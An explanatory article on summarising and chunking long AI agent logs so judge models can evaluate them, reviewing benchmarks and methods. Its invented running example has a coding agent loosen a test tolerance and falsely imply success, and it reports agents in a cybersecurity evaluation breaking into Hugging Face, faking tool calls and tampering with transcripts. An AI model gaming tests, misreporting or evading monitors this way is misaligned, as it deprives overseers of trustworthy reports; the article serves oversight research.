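# Summarising long AI agent logs for evaluation

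## What an agent log contains and why a judge struggles to read it whole

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns by calling tools, such as a terminal or a web browser, and reading the results. A step is one message from the agent, together with its tool call and the result. The full sequence of steps in a run is the trajectory, and its stored text is the log (often called a "transcript" or "trace"). Evaluators read logs because a final score doesn't show why an agent passed or failed. An agent can pass a test by weakening it, or fail because of a fault in its environment. Transluce, which develops a log-reading tool called Docent, found that one security benchmark was missing software packages. Adding them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%.

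A second language model, the judge, now does much of the reading and scores or labels each run against written criteria. Every judge has a context window, the largest amount of text it can take in at once. Developers measure this in tokens, each roughly three-quarters of an English word.

A log opens with the task's instructions, its rules and a description of the tools. It then records the agent's written reasoning and tool calls, which are usually short, and the tool results. The results are often long, since a test suite can print thousands of lines and opening a file can copy the whole file into the log. The log also includes any messages people send during the run. An agent may also hand work to sub-agents, whose own trajectories can make up most of the log. In one AI research run that Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues analysed for the UK AI Security Institute in *Transect* (2026),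 sub-agents produced 89% of the almost 13 million tokens.

Long logs also contain compaction events. When a run outgrows the agent's context window, the software around the agent replaces the earlier part with a summary, and the agent then works from that summary. A reader who overlooks this can misjudge what follows, for example by blaming bad planning when an agent repeats work because it lost the record of it. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents that work in a terminal, describes a batch of runs in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed because of a mismatch in length settings. The agents kept only a fragment of their history and repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

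### The tolerance run

The following example is invented. A coding agent takes 240 steps of 2,500 tokens each. At step 140 it starts a slow test. At step 141, while the test is running, it writes that it will loosen a test's tolerance (the margin within which a computed number counts as correct) and restore it before finishing. The slow test returns at step 142, and at step 143 the agent makes the edit without comment. It never restores the tolerance, and at step 240 it reports that all tests pass.

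No single step looks bad. The plan at step 141 is reasonable, the edit at step 143 is ordinary, and the final report is literally true, since the tests do pass with the wider margin. A reader can see the fault only by putting the three together and noticing what did not happen between steps 144 and 240.

The whole log comes to 240 steps × 2,500 tokens = 600,000 tokens. If the judge has a context window of 200,000 tokens, it can read at most 80 steps at once, and fewer because the criteria and the answer must also fit. If an evaluator cuts the log into equal thirds, the promise and the edit land in the middle third and the final report in the last, so the judge never sees all three together. Steps 141 and 143 total 5,000 tokens, less than 1% of the log.

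Long logs create three problems, and solving one does not solve the others. The log may not fit in the judge's context window. Even if it fits, the judge may miss the evidence. People may also lack the time to check what the judge reports.

### Logs that do not fit

Real logs were already this long in 2025. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 148 agent logs in which human annotators marked the errors. The logs come from GAIA, where agents answer hard questions by searching the web, and SWE-bench, where they fix bugs in real software projects. By the GPT-4.1 tokenizer, the SWE-bench logs average about 617,000 tokens, close to the length of the tolerance run, and the longest exceeds 2 million. The GAIA logs average about 287,000 tokens, and one reaches 7.5 million. Three of the eight models tested as judges could not process the SWE-bench logs.

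Some logs still don't fit in the context windows of newer models. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro over the same logs. Between 6% and 9% of the GAIA logs overflowed the window, as did 22% to 29% of the SWE-bench logs. Agents now take on longer tasks too, and Pilditch and colleagues describe evaluations that produce millions, and sometimes billions, of tokens.

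### Logs that fit, and evidence that the judge still misses

In TRAIL, the judge receives the entire raw log and has to list each error with its category and the span where it occurs. A span is one recorded unit of activity, such as a single model call or tool call. The strictest score, joint accuracy, requires both the category and the location to be right. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on GAIA and 5% on SWE-bench. Nearly every model scored zero on context handling failures, where an agent loses track of earlier information or instructions. The tolerance run would probably belong in this category.

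Scores also fell as logs grew. Deshpande and colleagues report a correlation of −0.38 between input length and accuracy in locating errors, and of −0.29 between input length and joint accuracy. Both correlations are moderate, and they don't isolate the effect of length, because a long log often comes from a hard task, whose errors may be harder to spot at any length.

*StepShield* (2026) found a similar decline in much shorter runs. It tests whether detectors catch a rogue agent early, and its language-model judge scored 0.71 on trajectories of 3 to 8 steps, 0.59 on 9 to 14 and 0.47 on 15 to 20. Overflow is an unlikely explanation for runs of twenty steps. The more telling experiment varied how much history the judge saw. With the current step alone it scored 0.52, with the five preceding steps 0.59, and with all preceding steps 0.55. The differences are small, but more text did not simply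 mean better judgement. (A five-step lookback would connect steps 141 and 143 of the tolerance run. It would be no help at step 240, which comes 97 steps after the edit.)

Screenshots seem to have the same effect. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that adding more images from the same run lowered a judge's accuracy even when the decisive image was present, while adding as many meaningless images did not.

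The largest effect comes from TRAIL. *AgentCompass* (2025) replaced the single reading with a multi-stage pipeline and improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro, though barely on the longer SWE-bench logs. Madvil and colleagues then used the same model, GPT-5.4, both as a judge of the whole log and inside a framework that assesses each span separately and adds some checks on the whole run.

| Judge | Location, GAIA | Location, SWE-bench | Joint, GAIA | Joint, SWE-bench |
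|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole log | 0.546 | 0.238 | 0.183 | 0.050 |
| Multi-stage pipeline | 0.657 | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.4, whole log | 0.292 | 0.070 | 0.146 | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4, span by span | 0.823 | 0.860 | 0.616 | 0.638 |

The whole-log figures for GPT-5.4 cover only the logs that fit, so overflow cannot explain them. There are several reasons to be cautious about the large gap. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software. Their framework differs from the plain judge not only in input length but also in its detailed rubrics and its use of a separate model to translate findings into TRAIL's categories. The location score is the share of flagged spans that the annotators had also flagged, so it does not penalise a judge for errors it misses. The annotations are also inconsistent. In one log that Madvil and colleagues show, the same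 malformed tool call counts as a tool error in two steps and a model error in the next two.

Deshpande and colleagues count 575 spans with errors out of 1,987, so flagging spans at random should score about 0.29 if that proportion holds in both sets. GPT-5.4 did no better than this at locating errors on GAIA (0.292) and much worse on SWE-bench (0.070). Yet the same judge did fairly well at naming the kinds of error in a log, with F1 scores (which balance missed errors against false alarms) of 0.434 and 0.504, not very far behind the framework's 0.547 and 0.698. To report a location, it has to copy the right 16-character identifier from hundreds of thousands of tokens, so some of its low location scores may come from miscopied identifiers rather than from failing to notice errors. That would still be a real failure for anyone who wants to check the judge's claim against the log.

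A further audit, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), gave GPT-4o the name, status and attributes of each step in 143 TRAIL logs. GPT-4o came within two steps of the marked error in 18% of the logs but never picked the exact step. Always picking the middle step was exactly right for 10% of the GAIA logs and 3% of the SWE-bench logs. GPT-4o is an old model, so this result is weak evidence about current judges.

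The evidence so far suggests that reading a log in smaller pieces helps a judge more than a larger context window does. A window of a million tokens would easily hold the tolerance run, but it wouldn't make 5,000 relevant tokens easier to find among 600,000. Better models should help somewhat. In TRAIL, judges ranked in nearly the same order as they did on general tests of long-context reading, and OpenAI's o3 did a little better when it reasoned for longer. The newest judge in these comparisons is GPT-5.4, and later models may well do better.

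### People who lack the time to check

The TRAIL annotators spent 30 to 40 minutes on each log. The tolerance run would come to about 450,000 words, which would take 30 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so the annotators can hardly have read logs of that size word by word. Pilditch and colleagues point out that the work also takes scarce expertise, because a reviewer has to connect events that are far apart in the log. They add that reviewers' hours cannot grow as fast as the volume of logs. The abstract of a 2026 ICML keynote, *From Scores to Process Evidence*, makes the same complaint and adds that long evaluations are costly to run, so samples are small.

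In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how outsiders read the records. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had six days on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long.

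The three researchers delegated most of the reading to AI agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript twelve times, one context window at a time, each time looking for a particular behaviour such as deceiving humans or tampering with transcripts. For each window, it listed the most relevant entries, explained what was happening and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the top-rated entries along with random samples and wrote up their conclusions. The researchers themselves read many of the messages and parts of many transcripts, mostly parts that an agent had picked out. The investigation used roughly $400,000 in API credits.

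The analysis agents read the material, but they produced well over a thousand pages of output, and for several sweeps the researchers had no time to read much of it. Some of the errors they caught were serious. An early sweep for deception missed the faked tool calls that some agents had inserted in their own transcripts. A later sweep for tampering found 96 affected transcripts but missed at least one known case. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. When one agent gave a malicious code change a harmless-looking description, the analysis reported the change without making clear that this was deceptive. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

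METR also could not rule out deliberate distortion, since GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the incident. Overall, METR judged that a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but that nobody could have done the work in six days without AI readers.

### Reading the whole log, and other ways to avoid it

Reading the whole log is still the best starting point when the log is short. It takes one call to the judge, and no intermediate text can drop or distort anything. Some faults also show up only across a run. Madvil and colleagues describe an agent that had to find two figures in a video but invented them. Assessing the spans one by one caught a malformed tool call but missed the poor searching and the repeated futile calls. Checks on the whole run caught those faults but missed the malformed call. None of the tests gives a length at which whole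 reading stops being safe. *StepShield* reports a decline within twenty steps, so a log that fits in the context window can still be too long to read whole.

The simplest alternative to summarising a longer log is to truncate it. If an evaluator keeps only the last 80 steps of the tolerance run, the judge sees the report that all tests pass but not the promise or the edit. Keeping the first 40 and the last 40 steps has the same result. Truncation is reasonable when the criteria concern only the final state.

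Random sampling works better for estimating how common something is. METR drew 100 messages at random and had an agent trace each to its author. The agent found the exact action for 93 and likely authors for six more, which supported the claim that the transcripts covered nearly all the agents on the board. Sampling works poorly for a single rare event. A random 80 of the 240 steps would include both step 141 and step 143 only about 11% of the time, and no sample can show that the agent never restored the tolerance.

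Searching takes little compute and can be exact. OpenAI assembled most of METR's transcripts by searching for a single text pattern, the name of the message board. In the tolerance run, a search for "tolerance" would find the promise at step 141, but it would miss the edit if the setting is named "atol" in the code. A search for every later change to the same test file would show that the agent never restored the old value, but only an evaluator who already suspected that file would think to run it.

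## Shortening the log and cutting it into chunks

An evaluator can remove much of a log before any model reads it, mostly from the tool results. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which studied runs by recent models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, found that tool results took up the largest share of the agent's context and kept growing as the run went on. Much of this text can be repetitive. An agent that opens the same file four times leaves four copies of it in the log, and a failing test suite may print nearly the same output each time it runs.

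Ordinary code can find and remove such copies with little computation and the same result every time. If the log is still too long, the evaluator can shorten every step, drop some steps, or cut the log into runs of consecutive entries, called chunks, and have a model read one chunk at a time.

### Shortening every step to fit a budget

*Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteTrajEval, a system that Huawei uses on its own agents. LiteTrajEval shortens a log to a fixed length and passes the result to a judge in a single call.

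The system first converts the log into a standard form that contains the task, the final answer and a numbered list of steps. Each step has an input, an output and a status of normal, warning or error. Pattern-matching rules, which a language model writes in advance from a sample of past outputs, determine the status. An output that matches no rule counts as normal. After this conversion, the system uses no model until the judge.

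It then rewrites structured output, such as tables, in a more compact notation. Next it replaces any text that already appeared in an earlier step with a short marker. Each step keeps its place, input and status, so the judge can still tell, for example, that the agent opened a file for the fourth time.

Finally, the system shares a fixed budget of characters among the outputs. Each step has a guaranteed minimum:

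m_i = min(ℓ_i, M_status), with M_normal < M_warning < M_error

Here ℓ_i is the length of step i's output after the earlier shortening, and M is the minimum length that the evaluator sets for each status. An output shorter than its minimum stays whole.

When the outputs are too long in total, the system shortens the normal ones first. It cuts the longest to the length of the next longest, then shortens those two together, and continues until the log fits or every normal output is down to its minimum. If the log is still too long, it shortens the warnings and then, if necessary, the errors. Suppose three normal steps returned 20,000, 8,000 and 500 characters, a failed step returned 6,000, and the minimum for a normal step is 1,000. To fit all four outputs into 15,000 characters, the system cuts the longest to 8,000 and then cuts both long outputs to 4,250. The short output and the error stay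 whole.

Within an output, the system keeps the passages most relevant to the task and the step's input, and avoids passages similar to those already kept. If the log is still too long with every step at its minimum, the system truncates it.

Exact values need special care. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports preliminary experiments in which prose and code tolerated heavy compression, but changing one character of a file path or identifier could make an agent's later action fail. Judges need exact values too. In the tolerance run, the edit at step 143 might change a single number from 0.000001 to 0.001. If the agent later reopens the file, the new copy will be nearly identical to the old one. Removing only exact repeats is safer than using LiteTrajEval, which also removes near-exact repeats and could replace the new copy with a marker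 that points to the old number.

### How well LiteTrajEval works

Phan and colleagues tested the system on 73 failed runs in which people had marked where things went wrong. Of these, 44 came from Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents, and 29 from τ-retail, where an agent serves a shop's customers under a set of policies. They compared the system with AgentRx, a diagnosis system that makes several model calls per log.

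In the table, "detected" is the share of runs in which the evaluator flagged any step. "Located" is the share of marked failures within three steps of a flagged step, counting only runs with a flagged step. The cost covers all 73 runs.

| Evaluator | Detected, Magentic-One | Located, Magentic-One | Detected, τ-retail | Located, τ-retail | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRx, GPT-5-mini | 98% | 45% | 86% | 59% | $2.46 |
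| LiteTrajEval, GPT-5-mini | 98% | 83% | 90% | 82% | $0.42 |
| LiteTrajEval, DeepSeek-v4-flash | 100% | 73% | 83% | 78% | $0.11 |
| LiteTrajEval's status rules, no judge | 57% | 48% | 31% | 55% | – |

With the same judge model, LiteTrajEval also took about 31 minutes in total, against almost four and a half hours for AgentRx.

The last row shows why rules alone are not enough. In one τ-retail run, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose from a pending order. The agent said this was possible, but the cancellation tool works only on whole orders, and the agent cancelled the entire order. Nothing in the run registered as an error. A reader can spot the fault only by comparing the customer's request, the agent's answer and the outcome, much as in the tolerance run.

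These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the shortening itself helped. Phan and colleagues don't report testing the same judge on the unshortened logs, which would be the obvious control. Even the longest log, at about 361,000 characters or roughly 90,000 tokens, would have fitted in the judge's context window. The τ-retail logs average only 36,000 characters, already below the 50,000-character budget, so the gains there probably come mostly from the judge's instructions.

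The scoring is also generous. Every run in the test had failed, so false alarms on good runs couldn't be counted, and an evaluator that flagged a step in every log would score 100% on detection. Extra guesses don't lower the location score either. In the garden hose case, LiteTrajEval listed three steps and AgentRx listed one.

The tolerance run is much longer than anything in this test. It has about 2.4 million characters, assuming four characters per token. A budget of 50,000 characters would leave about 208 per step. A budget of 600,000 would leave 2,500 per step, a quarter of the original, and would fit in a 200,000-token window. Steps 141 and 143 would both count as normal, because the rules are based on signs of trouble in the outputs and neither output shows any. So the promise would get no special protection, though it is short and the system cuts the longest outputs first.

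Huawei uses LiteTrajEval to evaluate hundreds of runs a day by an agent that diagnoses cloud incidents. Most of the saving there comes from a few steps with very large outputs, such as log queries. Phan and colleagues suggest having a model summarise only those steps. This seems a sensible compromise, since it would take a few extra model calls rather than one for every step.

### Dropping the oldest steps

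Truncation is a much simpler method. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a system that looks for the step that caused a failure. The system gives a small open model the task description and the steps up to the one it is scoring, and computes a score from the model's internal activations. If the input exceeds 8,192 tokens, the system drops the oldest steps one at a time, but always keeps the task description and the step being scored.

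In the tolerance run, 8,192 tokens would hold three steps and a task description of up to 692 tokens. When the system scores step 143, the model can still read step 141, so the promise and the edit appear together. At step 144 the promise is no longer in the input, and at step 240 the model reads only steps 238 to 240.

This truncation is a problem because the method is meant to trace late symptoms back to an early mistake. It measures how much attention the model pays to each earlier step while reading a later one, and a step cut from the input receives none. With Qwen3.5-9B, the system picked the right step in 48% of runs with at most ten turns, and in 34% of runs in a set that averaged 52 turns. Truncation may explain part of the difference, but longer runs also offer more steps to choose from, and the score was even lower (23%) on a set that averaged 29 turns. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues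 did not vary the input limit, so its effect is unknown.

An evaluator can also drop the part of a log that comes before a compaction event. Meridian Labs' documentation page *Multi Agent* describes how Inspect Scout, a tool for scanning agent logs, handles compaction. By default, Inspect Scout joins the text from before and after each compaction so that the scanning model reads the full conversation. An evaluator can also set it to scan only what follows the last compaction. If the tolerance run had a compaction at step 200, that setting would discard both the promise and the edit.

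### Cutting at safe points

Chunking keeps all the text but spreads it over several model calls. The simplest way is to cut after a fixed number of entries, where an entry is either an agent's message with its tool call or the result that comes back. But a cut can separate a tool call from its result, leaving the call at the end of one chunk and the result at the start of the next. The judge may then blame the agent for a gap that the cutting created.

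*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), by Huawei's CodeArts Model Team, proposes a method called STITCH that tries to avoid this. The team uses it to pick out the good parts of coding agents' logs as training data, with a language model as the judge. The rule for placing each cut is:

t_k = min(S_k ∪ {t_(k−1) + L_max})

Here the k-th cut falls after entry number t_k, and t_0 is 0. S_k is the set of safe cut points at least L_min entries after the previous cut. A point is safe if a tool has just returned its result or the user has just sent a new instruction. No point is safe while a tool call is still waiting for its result.

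The software counts L_min entries from the previous cut and then cuts at the first safe point. If it finds no safe point within L_max entries, it cuts at L_max anyway. The last chunk ends where the log ends.

Because of the forced cut, STITCH can still split a call from its result, for example when an agent starts a long job and does other work for the next hundred entries. The rule also counts entries rather than tokens. One entry may be a ten-word command and the next an entire file, so a 60-entry limit doesn't guarantee that a chunk will fit in the judge's context window.

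Inspect Scout instead bases segment length on the scanning model's context window. Since March 2026, it has automatically split long logs into segments that fit within 80% of the available context, according to its release notes (Meridian Labs, 2026). An evaluator could combine the two ideas by first shortening any single entry that exceeds a token limit, then cutting at the last safe point before that limit.

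### The tolerance run in twelve chunks

The tolerance run has 480 entries, two per step. If L_min is 40 and L_max is 60, the first six cuts fall every 40 entries, at the ends of steps 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120.

The seventh cut would normally come after entry 280, at the end of step 140. But the slow test has just started and is still running at the end of step 141, so neither point is safe. The result arrives at step 142, so the cut comes after entry 284. The remaining cuts come after entries 324, 364, 404 and 444, and the log ends at entry 480. This gives 12 chunks of roughly 50,000 tokens each.

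(The software has to recognise that the test is still running. A cruder check that accepted any response from a tool would take the notice that the test had started as its result, and would cut at step 140 after all.)

The delay also separates the promise at step 141, which is now in chunk 7, from the edit at step 143, which opens chunk 8. Plain cuts every 40 entries would have split the slow test from its result, but they would have kept the promise and the edit together in steps 141 to 160. STITCH's rule only keeps a call with its result. Cutting between subgoals might keep a reason with its action more often, if the log shows where the subgoals begin and end.

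### Carrying a summary from one chunk to the next

With the promise and the edit in different chunks, something has to carry the promise across. STITCH uses a running summary, a short text that the judge updates after each chunk:

(S_k, m_k) = f_map(B_k, m_(k−1))

B_k is the k-th chunk and m_(k−1) is the judge's summary after the previous chunk. The judge (f_map) uses these to produce an updated summary, m_k, and a list of scored segments, S_k. Each segment covers one subtask and includes its first and last entries, a description and a score from 1 to 10. The paper also uses S_k for the safe cut points, which are unrelated to these segments.

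When the judge reaches chunk 8 of the tolerance run, it reads the edit together with m_7. If m_7 mentions the promise, the judge can recognise the edit as part of the agent's plan. Otherwise, the judge sees an unexplained change that weakens a test.

The promise has to be carried much further, because the agent's final report is in chunk 12. The judge can detect the broken promise there only if all five summaries from m_7 to m_11 preserve it. If each summary had, for illustration, an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance of the promise reaching chunk 12 would be 0.9^5, or about 59%. Nothing in chunks 9 to 11 refers to the promise, and a summary that has to stay short tends to lose old details.

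After the last chunk has been processed, the reduce stage uses one more call to merge the chunk results into an assessment of the whole run. This call receives the scored segments but not the running summaries, so the final assessment leaves out any promise that is recorded in a running summary but not in a segment's description.

Larger chunks would mean fewer handovers, but the judge would be more likely to miss things in each one. The closest experiment on this trade-off is *Traj-CoA* (2025), which predicts lung cancer risk from patient records by passing summaries along a chain of models. With the total text fixed at 80,000 tokens, chunks of 8,000 tokens gave better predictions than chunks of 2,000 or 16,000. The paper's explanation is that small chunks create a long chain in which early details get lost, while large chunks make details in the middle easy to miss.

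The 8,000-token figure may not carry over to agent logs. At that size, the tolerance run would become 75 chunks, with about 30 handovers between the promise and the final report. The experiment also used only one random seed. Still, the result is a reason to try several chunk sizes rather than assume that smaller is better.

### Letting chunks overlap

Another remedy is to repeat the end of each chunk at the start of the next. If each chunk of the tolerance run repeats the last 10 entries before it, chunk 8 begins at step 138 and contains both the promise and the edit. Eleven overlaps of 10 entries add 110 entries, or about 23% more text. This seems worthwhile, because the judge can read the original words rather than rely on a summary of them. But an overlap helps only near a cut. The final report comes 99 steps after the promise, which is too far for any reasonable overlap to span.

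*VitaBench* (2025), a benchmark of interactive tasks for tool-using agents, judges long runs in overlapping windows. It carries a checklist from one window to the next instead of a running summary. Once the judge marks a criterion as met in any window, it stays met, and the run succeeds only if every criterion is met.

A checklist's wording stays the same throughout, but it has no place to record the agent's promise. Permanent marks suit criteria that need to be met only once, such as "the agent books a table", but not criteria that can stop being true. For example, "the tests keep their original tolerances" is true for the first 142 steps of the tolerance run and false afterwards. A judge that marked it as met in the first window could never remove the mark.

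The opening of the log is worth repeating in every chunk. *KLong* (2026), which trains agents on very long tasks, splits their runs into overlapping pieces and keeps the opening segment, where the agent reads a research paper, at the start of each piece. For a judge, the equivalent would be the task's instructions and rules. Without them, the judge of chunk 8 can't determine whether the agent was allowed to change the tests.

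### Summarising each step once

*AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to use applications such as GitHub and Notion, where a run often exceeds 100,000 tokens. After each step, a model writes a summary of fewer than 500 words that records what the agent tried, what it found, any important decisions, and the file paths and identifiers it may need later. The agent works from the summaries of earlier steps and the full text of the last three.

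The scheme is for an agent at work, but a judge could read a finished log in the same way. At step 143, the judge would have steps 141 to 143 in full, including both the promise and the edit. At step 240, it would have the last three steps in full and only summaries of the other 237, including step 141.

The main advantage is that the summaries are never rewritten. In STITCH, the promise could be lost in any of five rewrites, whereas here it could be lost only when the summary is first written. That could still happen, because the model is also instructed to leave out generic reasoning and might mistake a passing remark about a tolerance for it.

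The drawback is that the summariser rereads all the earlier summaries at every step, so its input keeps growing. At the 500-word limit, 237 summaries come to about 158,000 tokens, which would take up most of a 200,000-token window. At 100 words each, they come to about 32,000 tokens, which is much more practical, but the rereading still adds up to about 3.8 million tokens over the run, more than six times the length of the log.

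The table applies each method to the tolerance run. It assumes that the first three all use a running summary.

| Method | Slow test and its result | Promise and edit | How the promise reaches step 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cut every 40 entries | Split | Together | Through 4 running summaries |
| Safe cuts | Together | Split | Through 5 running summaries |
| Safe cuts with a 10-entry overlap | Together | Together | Through 4 running summaries |
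| Step summaries plus the last three steps | Together | Together | In one summary that stays unchanged |

The first row does better than the second on the promise only because of where the cuts happen to fall. If the slow test had started a few steps earlier or later, the second row could have done better.

### Evidence that careful chunking helps

The gains reported for STITCH are in models that the CodeArts team trained on the data STITCH selected. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 26.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified before this training, 34.4% after ordinary rejection sampling, which trains a model on a filtered set of runs, and 43.4% after training on STITCH's data. The two largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, improved by only about two points after training on STITCH's data.

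None of these comparisons isolates the effect of chunking. STITCH also uses a statistical filter to discard weak runs before the judge reads them, and it can extract good segments from runs that are poor overall. Either could account for the gains. The CodeArts team says fixed-length cuts distort a judge's assessments. This is plausible, but the team reports no comparison of safe cuts with fixed-length ones, of the judge with and without a running summary, or of the judge's scores with human ones.

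AgentBrew offers no evidence on this point either, because Lyu and colleagues used the same memory scheme for every method they compared.

Work on agents that summarise their own context offers some indirect evidence that the position of a cut matters. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents choose when to summarise, with guidance to do so after finishing a subtask and not in the middle of a derivation. This matched or beat summarising at fixed intervals and used far fewer tokens. Without the guidance, open models often summarised at unhelpful moments or not at all. A judge has a different job from an agent that must continue its task from the summary, so it may be more or less sensitive to a bad cut.

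A direct test would be fairly easy to run. An evaluator could give one judge the same logs with known errors, such as those in TRAIL, several times, changing only how the logs are cut and what information passes between chunks. Until then, safe cuts with a small overlap are a reasonable default. They need no extra model calls, and the overlap handles cases where a safe cut separates a reason from the action that follows it.

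## Writing a structured record of each step

After splitting the log into pieces, an evaluator has to decide what a model should record about each one. A paragraph of prose is the simplest thing to request, but it can read smoothly while leaving out something important. For example, the sentence "The agent adjusted a test setting and moved on to the next module" omits which setting changed, by how much and why. A reader can't tell whether the agent gave no reason or the summariser skipped it.

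With fixed fields, the summariser fills in the same short form for every step. If the agent made an edit without explaining it, the field for the agent's words is empty, so the gap is easy to see. Code can also search the fields without calling a model, for example to list every unexplained edit or every step that touched a particular file.

An empty field can mean that nothing happened, that the log doesn't settle the question, or that the summariser failed. A model may also guess just because the form has a field to fill. It helps to let the summariser enter "none" when the log shows there was nothing to report and "not shown" when the log leaves the question open. A blank field then points to a fault in the summariser, and code can send the step back for another attempt.

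### A record with six fields

The record proposed here covers one step.

| Field | Contents | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Step | The step's number in the log | Code |
| Said | Any reason, plan, promise or claim in the agent's message, in its own words | Model |
| Did | The tool call, with exact file names, commands and values | Code where possible |
| Changed | What was different afterwards, judging by the result | Model, or code that compares files |
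| Errors | Error messages and warnings | Code, then model |
| Source | The log entries, and lines if necessary, that the record rests on | Code |

"Did" and "Changed" are separate because an action can fail. "Said" is separate from both because an agent can misdescribe an action, or announce one and never take it. Several published systems use some of these fields, but mostly for purposes other than judging an agent's conduct.

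### Recording what changed

The best evidence for the "Changed" field comes from computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by clicking and typing. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes Behavior Judge, a system that runs an agent several times on the same task. One model turns each run into a "behavior narrative", a list of facts about what each action changed, and another model compares the narratives to pick the best run.

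To write the facts for one action, the model receives a screenshot from before the action, the action as code, and a screenshot from three seconds afterwards. The delay allows time for slow changes, such as a page loading. For clicks and drags, software marks the pointer's position on the first screenshot and adds a close-up of the affected area to the second. The model lists the changes the action caused and ignores unrelated ones, such as the system clock advancing.

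The instructions also tell the model never to assume that an action worked without clear evidence in the screenshots. If an agent clicks "Save" and nothing happens, the agent may continue as though it had saved the file, but the model should record that nothing changed. The finished narrative contains the first screenshot, the facts in order and the last screenshot.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared this format with three others on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work on an Ubuntu desktop. An agent using GPT-5 Mini attempted each task ten times, and the judge picked one of the attempts. On average, 49.8% of attempts succeeded.

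| What the judge read | Success rate of the chosen runs |
|---|---|
| Facts about each action | 60.2% |
| A caption for each screenshot | 56.8% |
| Screenshots only | 56.0% |
| A summary of three to six sentences | 55.0% |

The facts scored 5.2 points higher than the short summary, or about 19 tasks. Some of that gap may come from length, since a few sentences can't hold as much as a list covering every action. The captions are a fairer comparison because they also cover the whole run, though each caption describes one screen while a fact compares two. The facts scored 3.4 points higher than the captions, or about 12 tasks. The screenshot baseline is weak because the judge saw only five screenshots from each of the ten runs, to stay within the context window. Each format also has a single score with no margin of error, so chance may explain part of the smaller gaps.

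In another experiment, they varied which model wrote the facts and which one judged, using runs from Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model that succeeded 33.3% of the time. When Qwen did both, the chosen runs succeeded 40.9% of the time. Using GPT-5 only to write the facts raised this to 44.7%, using it only as the judge raised it to 49.4%, and using it for both raised it to 51.5%. The stronger judge helped more than the stronger writer, which is encouraging for an evaluator who wants to use a cheap model to write hundreds of records.

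The writer's mistakes can still lead the judge to choose the wrong run. In a test with GPT-5 as the agent, 159 tasks had both successful and failed runs to choose from. The judge chose correctly in 78.4% of them, according to OSWorld's scripts. When people inspected the other 35 tasks, they found that most of the chosen runs were acceptable, which raised the figure to 92.8% and left 12 real mistakes. Eight of these came from factual errors in the record. In one, the writer missed a minus sign and recorded a colour setting of −17.0 as 17.0.

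The other four involved a helper agent that edits files by writing code. One task was to hide the rows of a spreadsheet that contained "N/A". In one run, the main agent didn't notice that the helper had already hidden them and tried to do it again by clicking. In another, it checked the helper's work and stopped. The judge chose the first run. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues explain that the clicking produced a detailed narrative, while the helper's work appeared as one brief step. An evaluator could reduce this bias by writing longer records for steps that change more, so that a command that alters fifty files gets a longer record than a single click.

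This experiment tests whether a judge can pick the run that best completes a task, but someone looking for misconduct usually has only one run and has to decide whether the agent broke a rule. An agent can also complete a task by breaking a rule, and a script that checks only the final state would count that as a success. The narratives also leave out the agent's reasoning. In the tolerance run, a narrative would include the edit at step 143 but not the promise at step 141, because the promise changed nothing.

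### Recording what the agent said and did

In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write one summary for each run of a coding agent. Each summary has four fields: the task goal, the context explored, the edits executed and an overview of the path the agent took. They use summaries of older agents' runs to choose a tenth of a benchmark's tasks and to train a predictor that estimates a new agent's score on the whole benchmark from its runs on those tasks.

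They tell the summariser to describe observable actions and edits, and not to infer whether the work was correct or what unobserved reasoning lay behind it. This is a good rule for step records too, because a record containing the phrase "correctly fixed the bug" gives the judge a verdict from a model that may have seen only one step. The record should still quote any reason the agent wrote down, since that is observable, but leave open how far to believe it.

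Their summariser also receives the benchmark's reference patch, a known correct change to the code, which helps it describe different runs in comparable terms. But the patch may also lead it to concentrate on the files the patch changes and miss an unexpected edit elsewhere, so an evaluator who cares about side effects should leave the patch out.

Duan and colleagues also measured how close each field was in meaning to the original task description and to the agent's final patch, on a scale where 1 means identical. The task goal was close to the task description (0.776), and the edits were fairly close to the patch (0.670). The context and the path scored 0.533 or below against both. A "goal" field would therefore mostly repeat text the evaluator already has, so the step record omits it, and the judge can read the original task once.

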